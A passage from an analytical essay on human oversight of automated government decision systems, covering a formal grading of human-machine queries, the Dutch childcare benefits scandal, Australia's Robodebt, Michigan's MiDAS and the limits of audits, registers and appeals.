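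The Polish figures are a reason to also examine what happens to staff who disagree. An agency could count the extra steps and minutes that an override requires, and check whether officials who often object get worse appraisals or lose their contracts. Finding no such penalties would prove little if everyone were too frightened to object. Interviews can reveal fears that records don't show, but staff may not be frank with their employer, so an outside researcher would have to conduct them.

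An experiment would provide stronger evidence. For a few months, the agency could require officials in half its offices, chosen at random, to justify their decision in a sentence whether they accept or reject the output. If those offices override the output more often than the others, the extra effort of rejecting it was probably suppressing disagreement. The extra writing takes time, and officials may soon paste the same sentence into every case. The agency would also have to check whether the extra overrides were correct.

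An agency that could afford only one of these methods would probably learn most from planted errors, which test whether officials notice mistakes, at a modest cost. None of the methods fully captures cases that a caseworker effectively decides through the data she enters. To detect that, the agency could have several caseworkers enter data from the same interview or documents and compare their entries.

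### Grading the connection between person and machine

These measures all concern what the official does, whereas Chiodo and colleagues start with what the arrangement allows her to do. In their formal analysis, the machine's request for her input is a "real query" if different answers leave the machine with different sets of possible results.

Suppose benefit software asks an official, "Does the claimant's letter explain the extra income?" This is a real query if "yes" allows the payments to continue and "no" stops them. If the software stops the payments after either answer, the query is not real, however long the official spends reading the letter. Chiodo and colleagues also don't count the power to halt the process without a result, so an emergency stop alone does not make a query real.

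They use the number of real queries to grade arrangements:

| Grade | Real queries | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The official can let a proposed suspension go ahead or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The software offers suspension, a reduced payment or a request for documents, and she chooses |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | She and the software take turns, and her answers affect what it examines next |

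The grades correspond to concepts in computability theory. In trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, so the input alone determines the result. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question and the official's answer is the result. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine may query the official repeatedly and compute between queries. Each real query also reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point, so the official faces several small black boxes instead of one large one.

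Checklists such as Wagner's seven criteria mostly concern the official's working conditions, many of which are matters of degree. The formal analysis adds a prior question, which is whether any answer the official gives the software can change the result. If none can, more time and better training won't make her a decision-maker. An engineer can begin to check this by running old files through the software with different answers and comparing the results.

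Chiodo and colleagues admit that classifying a real system is difficult. A few examples can prove that an official's answer sometimes affects the outcome, but proving that it never does requires analysing the whole process. An agency might also build a facade, with software that displays many questions and ignores the answers.

The Polish software falls somewhere between two of the grades, endpoint action and involved interaction. The counsellor's 16 entries affected the score, so she had more influence than the 0.58 per cent override rate suggests, but the list of questions was fixed. In theory, a designer can replace any fixed list of questions with a single choice at the end, but this would often be impractical. Twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, would become a choice among 1,048,576 combinations of answers.

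A high grade also does not prove that anyone is deciding. The analysis treats the person as a source of answers without assuming the answers are good, so a counsellor who guesses all 16 entries in four minutes gets the same grade as one who listens carefully. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of ways arrangements fail, grouped under the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances. In Poland, a course on automation bias would not have fixed the four-minute interview (a workflow failure), the missing option for homelessness (an interface failure) or the fear of supervisors (partly an outside pressure).

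## Whether designers' choices can be brought under public control

If officials often approve whatever the software proposes, its designers' choices strongly influence their decisions. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were in effect legislating, and suggested several ways to hold them accountable. The Netherlands and Australia have since had large benefits scandals, and the official inquiries that followed give some idea of how well these remedies have worked.

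### The remedies of 2002

The first remedy was a review before a new law took effect. Officials would work out how the agency would turn the law into software, and tell parliament which policy choices this involved. Agencies would also describe their systems, and the links between them, in their annual reports. Because few members of parliament know much about computing, specialists at the national audit office or a separate supervisory authority could inspect the most important systems for them.

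Bovens and Zouridis suggested several ways to help people whom the rules fit badly. Hardship clauses would let an agency depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust. Panels of citizens would report unfair results so that designers could refine the system. An agency could also promise in a charter that a staff member would assess anyone's individual situation on request.

Finally, agencies would publish their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists online. Citizens could then check the decisions made in their own cases, and interest groups could challenge a designer's reading of the law in court.

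### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 a department of the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, traces what went wrong with the scheme. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit cases, recommended a hardship clause. The cabinet refused, in effect because the department had to work like a machine and exceptions would get in the way. Parliament considered adding a clause but passed the law without one.

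The department chose the harshest rule itself, as it was not in the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and in 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole allowance if they hadn't paid their share. He thought this was arguable, but said the department could also set a lower amount and should assess each case on its merits. The department chose to cancel the whole allowance, and later applied the same "all or nothing" approach to administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

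Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers 90 per cent, and a mother pays only €1,000 of her €1,200 share. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she must repay the entire €10,800, although it has already gone to the childcare provider. If the department based the allowance on the €11,800 actually paid, she would owe €180.

If the department thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, it also refused her a repayment plan based on her means. She then had to pay in 24 equal instalments, €450 a month in this example. Between 2012 and 2019 the department applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A random check later found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020. Some failed because staff had not properly recorded their reasons, so the figure doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the people were innocent.

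The software mainly selected cases. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) explained that from April 2013 to November 2019 a self-learning model gave draft decisions on rent and childcare allowances a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had time for. New applicants sometimes waited months for their money.

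Staff and data specialists in the department had chosen most of the model's indicators in 2013, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. They included nationality partly because a Bulgarian gang had recently defrauded the benefits system, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. In 2020 the data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. According to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2022), staff checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among them.

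Staff, not the model, decided whether anyone was entitled to an allowance. Much like Canada's visa officers, they saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. But hiding the score could not protect parents from a rule that turned a small mistake into a large debt. The model selected a vulnerable group, and officials then applied the rule to them by hand.

Managers were responsible for another part of the harm. From 2013 the department stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare provider, before investigating them individually. Senior officials assumed, without any figures to support this, that about 80 per cent of such a group were in the wrong. The department also had a financial motive, because it received €25 million for additional checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

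Frontline staff contributed as well. Weekly reports from the anti-fraud work show that caseworkers thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. The department sometimes lost documents that parents had sent in, and those parents then lost money for not providing them.

The law, the department's managers and the courts seem to have caused more of the harm than the software. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), also blamed the legislature, the executive and the courts. It called for a right to personal contact with the government, which resembles the charter Bovens and Zouridis proposed 22 years earlier.

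### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services developed it, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Benefit recipients reported their income every fortnight, and the tax office had their annual earnings. The scheme compared the two using income averaging, which treats annual earnings as if they had arrived evenly over the year.

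Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half, and truthfully reports no income. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200, a calculation using this average shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she gets a bill for A$5,200 that she doesn't owe.

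Averaging works for someone whose earnings are the same all year but fails for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department sent a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which criticises the previous government, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

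The Federal Court ruled in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, so the software was not just applying a harsh law too faithfully. The method of calculation was wrong, and the error reached hundreds of thousands of people because of the decision to send notices without having an official check them. Frontline staff had little to do with how the debts arose, although one who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen the mistake.

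Managers and politicians kept the Robodebt scheme going. According to the summary of the Royal Commission's July 2023 report, the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. The commission also heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

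### What ministers and managers approved

Ministers and managers formally approve every system, so defenders of the existing arrangements might argue that designers have always been under political control. The evidence from the two scandals conflicts on this point.

In the Netherlands, ministers approved the aims of the fraud policy but seem to have known little about its methods. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, supported the new anti-fraud team after a presentation from officials. He testified under oath that he did not know the team stopped parents' allowances en masse. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, approved a project against bad childminding agencies, but said he had not realised that it would work mainly by taking money from parents whose records contained errors. Both men had an obvious interest in denying knowledge, but the committee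 found very little trace of senior officials' concerns in the documents that ministers received.

The ministry itself did not know all the ways its staff had used the risk scores. In December 2021 it told parliament that staff had not used the model in the group fraud investigations. In April 2022 it had to correct this, because a screening team had added the scores to its assessments, and staff had also used them in inquiries into terrorist financing. It is very unlikely that ministers knowingly approved a use that the ministry discovered only years later.

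Still, they did have the power to stop the harm. On 9 October 2019 two state secretaries decided to replace the all-or-nothing rule with proportionate repayments, and the change took effect on 25 December, 11 weeks later. Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers, had supported a softer approach in late 2014 but dropped the matter after officials at the other ministry opposed it, although no programmer prevented him from insisting.

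Robodebt supports the defenders in that the officials in charge could have stopped the scheme, and by the end of 2016 they could read in the newspapers what was wrong with it. But it also damages the defenders' case, because this formal authority protected nobody while the officials in charge chose to continue. Bovens and Zouridis's remedies mostly aim to give politicians and citizens better information, which would have been more useful in the Dutch case than in the Australian one.

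### What agencies have had to disclose

Dutch courts have required something close to the public access that Bovens and Zouridis wanted. In May 2017 the Council of State ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature. Authorities used it when deciding on permits for livestock farms, and environmental groups had difficulty checking the results. The court held that an authority relying on such software must disclose its choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without being asked. Otherwise people who want to contest the decision cannot argue on equal terms.

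The ruling covers exactly what the 2002 thesis calls the discretion of designers, but it did not reach every important choice. The childcare model stayed in use for another two and a half years. Because the model only selected people for a check, a parent who appealed against a repayment demand might never have learned that there was a score to ask about. Disclosing a rule also does not make it fair, and the same court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

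That reversal also qualifies Zouridis and colleagues' claim that the detailed rules needed for automation leave judges little discretion. The legislature had not amended the relevant law when the court changed its position, so the judges had already had more discretion than they used.

When a member of parliament asked for the childcare model itself in 2021, the state secretary replied that it was an ICT facility and could not be turned into readable documents at the press of a button. She sent more than 70 documents instead. They included lists of indicators, but some indicators had never been used, others had been dropped, and the weights had changed as the model learned from new cases. A learned model is harder to read than the decision trees Bovens and Zouridis had in mind, which a patient citizen can follow.

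One indicator in those documents recorded the age of a person's citizen service number, and its stated purpose was "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands". The ministry took another five months to tell parliament about the connection with nationality. The comparison of the 79,000 selected people with all recipients was more informative than the list, because it showed what kinds of people the model selected. Agencies could publish such a comparison regularly without explaining how the model works.

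Algorithm registers, public lists in which agencies describe their systems, follow most directly from the 2002 proposal. The Dutch government opened one in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the register. The share may have risen since, but agencies fill in the register themselves, so it is least reliable for the systems they would rather not discuss.

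Auditors can look further. In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed at least one of its basic requirements. Some audits are narrower. According to a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, the central government auditor reviewed the tax authority's own investigation of selection by nationality. The auditor assessed whether the authority had followed its step-by-step plan correctly and whether others could trace the results. An agency might pass such an audit even if the plan itself was bad.

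Auditors also depend on the agency's cooperation. New York's unemployment agency claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the state comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the agency could not document the figure and refused to give them the data to assess it independently, according to Dedyaev. The audit was severe, but the comptroller had no power to enforce its findings.

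Such reviews have also come too late. The childcare department adopted its assessment of the model's privacy risks in March 2021, eight months after it had permanently shut the model down. Green's proposal to require public approval before an agency may use a system would at least correct the timing. The Standard reported that Australia's royal commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, which is essentially the supervisory authority Bovens and Zouridis had suggested.

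### Softening a rule that is in the code

Hardship clauses and citizens' panels address a different problem, which is central to Dedyaev's 2026 study of American welfare systems. He argues that discretion becomes asymmetric when an agency writes it into code. A frontline official can soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system.

He adds that one reason agencies seldom do so is that money saved and violations detected are easy to count and look good in a budget, while families that did not become homeless are much harder to count. This creates what Dedyaev calls a ratchet, in which routine political pressure pushes a system towards control and it takes a lawsuit, a new law or a scandal to push it back.

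His main example is Michigan's MiDAS, which was switched on by a single administrative decision in 2013. Undoing this took a legal settlement and new legislation in 2017, a 2022 state supreme court ruling that victims could seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and a compensation settlement in 2024.

The evidence for a general ratchet is weaker. Dedyaev studied six systems, chose each to illustrate a part of the mechanism, and did all the coding himself. He acknowledges that more documents exist where there was a conflict. Los Angeles County's homelessness programme did not drift towards control. In Washington State, the legislature made a programme for young people leaving foster care more supportive through two ordinary laws, in 2018 and 2022. Dedyaev counts these laws as outside intervention, but if ordinary legislation counts, almost any improvement to a public system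 will fit the theory.

In the Dutch scandal, officials applied the all-or-nothing rule by hand, and it still took ten years to soften. A rule that managers enforce strictly and courts uphold can be as rigid as code. Frontline discretion can also make a rule harsher, as it did for parents whom caseworkers labelled malicious, but a designer can build in an exception, such as a field that lets an official stop a debt and record why. The asymmetry exists where the software has no such field, and a hardship clause helps only if the agency provides the field and lets staff use it.

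Appeals are the usual remedy for people a system has treated wrongly. Dedyaev calls them the only built-in way back towards support and grades them by who bears the burden while the case continues. At the bottom of his scale, people have a formal right to appeal but can't use it in practice. Higher up, the agency suspends the penalty until someone reviews it, and at the top the agency bears the burden of its own errors. In Michigan, appeals went from formally available to practically inaccessible.

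In the childcare cases, appeals entrenched the rule. The tax authority sought court rulings to confirm its approach, and when the Council of State did not condemn it, officials told ministers that they had no legal alternative. The department also handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the staff who made the original decisions. Parents described their debts in letters to Asscher in 2013 and 2014, much as a citizens' panel might have done, but nobody was obliged to change anything in response.

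Australians who appealed against Robodebt debts often won, but their wins made little difference to anyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme remained in place. Suppose a faulty formula creates 10,000 wrongful debts. If 5 per cent of the people affected appeal and 80 per cent of those win, the tribunal cancels 400 debts, but the other 9,600 stand and the formula produces more the following month.

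An appeal would correct more if the agency had to treat each case it lost as a sign of a possible fault in the system. The agency would check whether the error came from a rule in the software. If it did, the agency would suspend other decisions that depended on that rule and tell the people affected without waiting for them to complain. This is easier with software than with the habits of many officials, because the agency can search its records for everyone to whom the system applied the rule.
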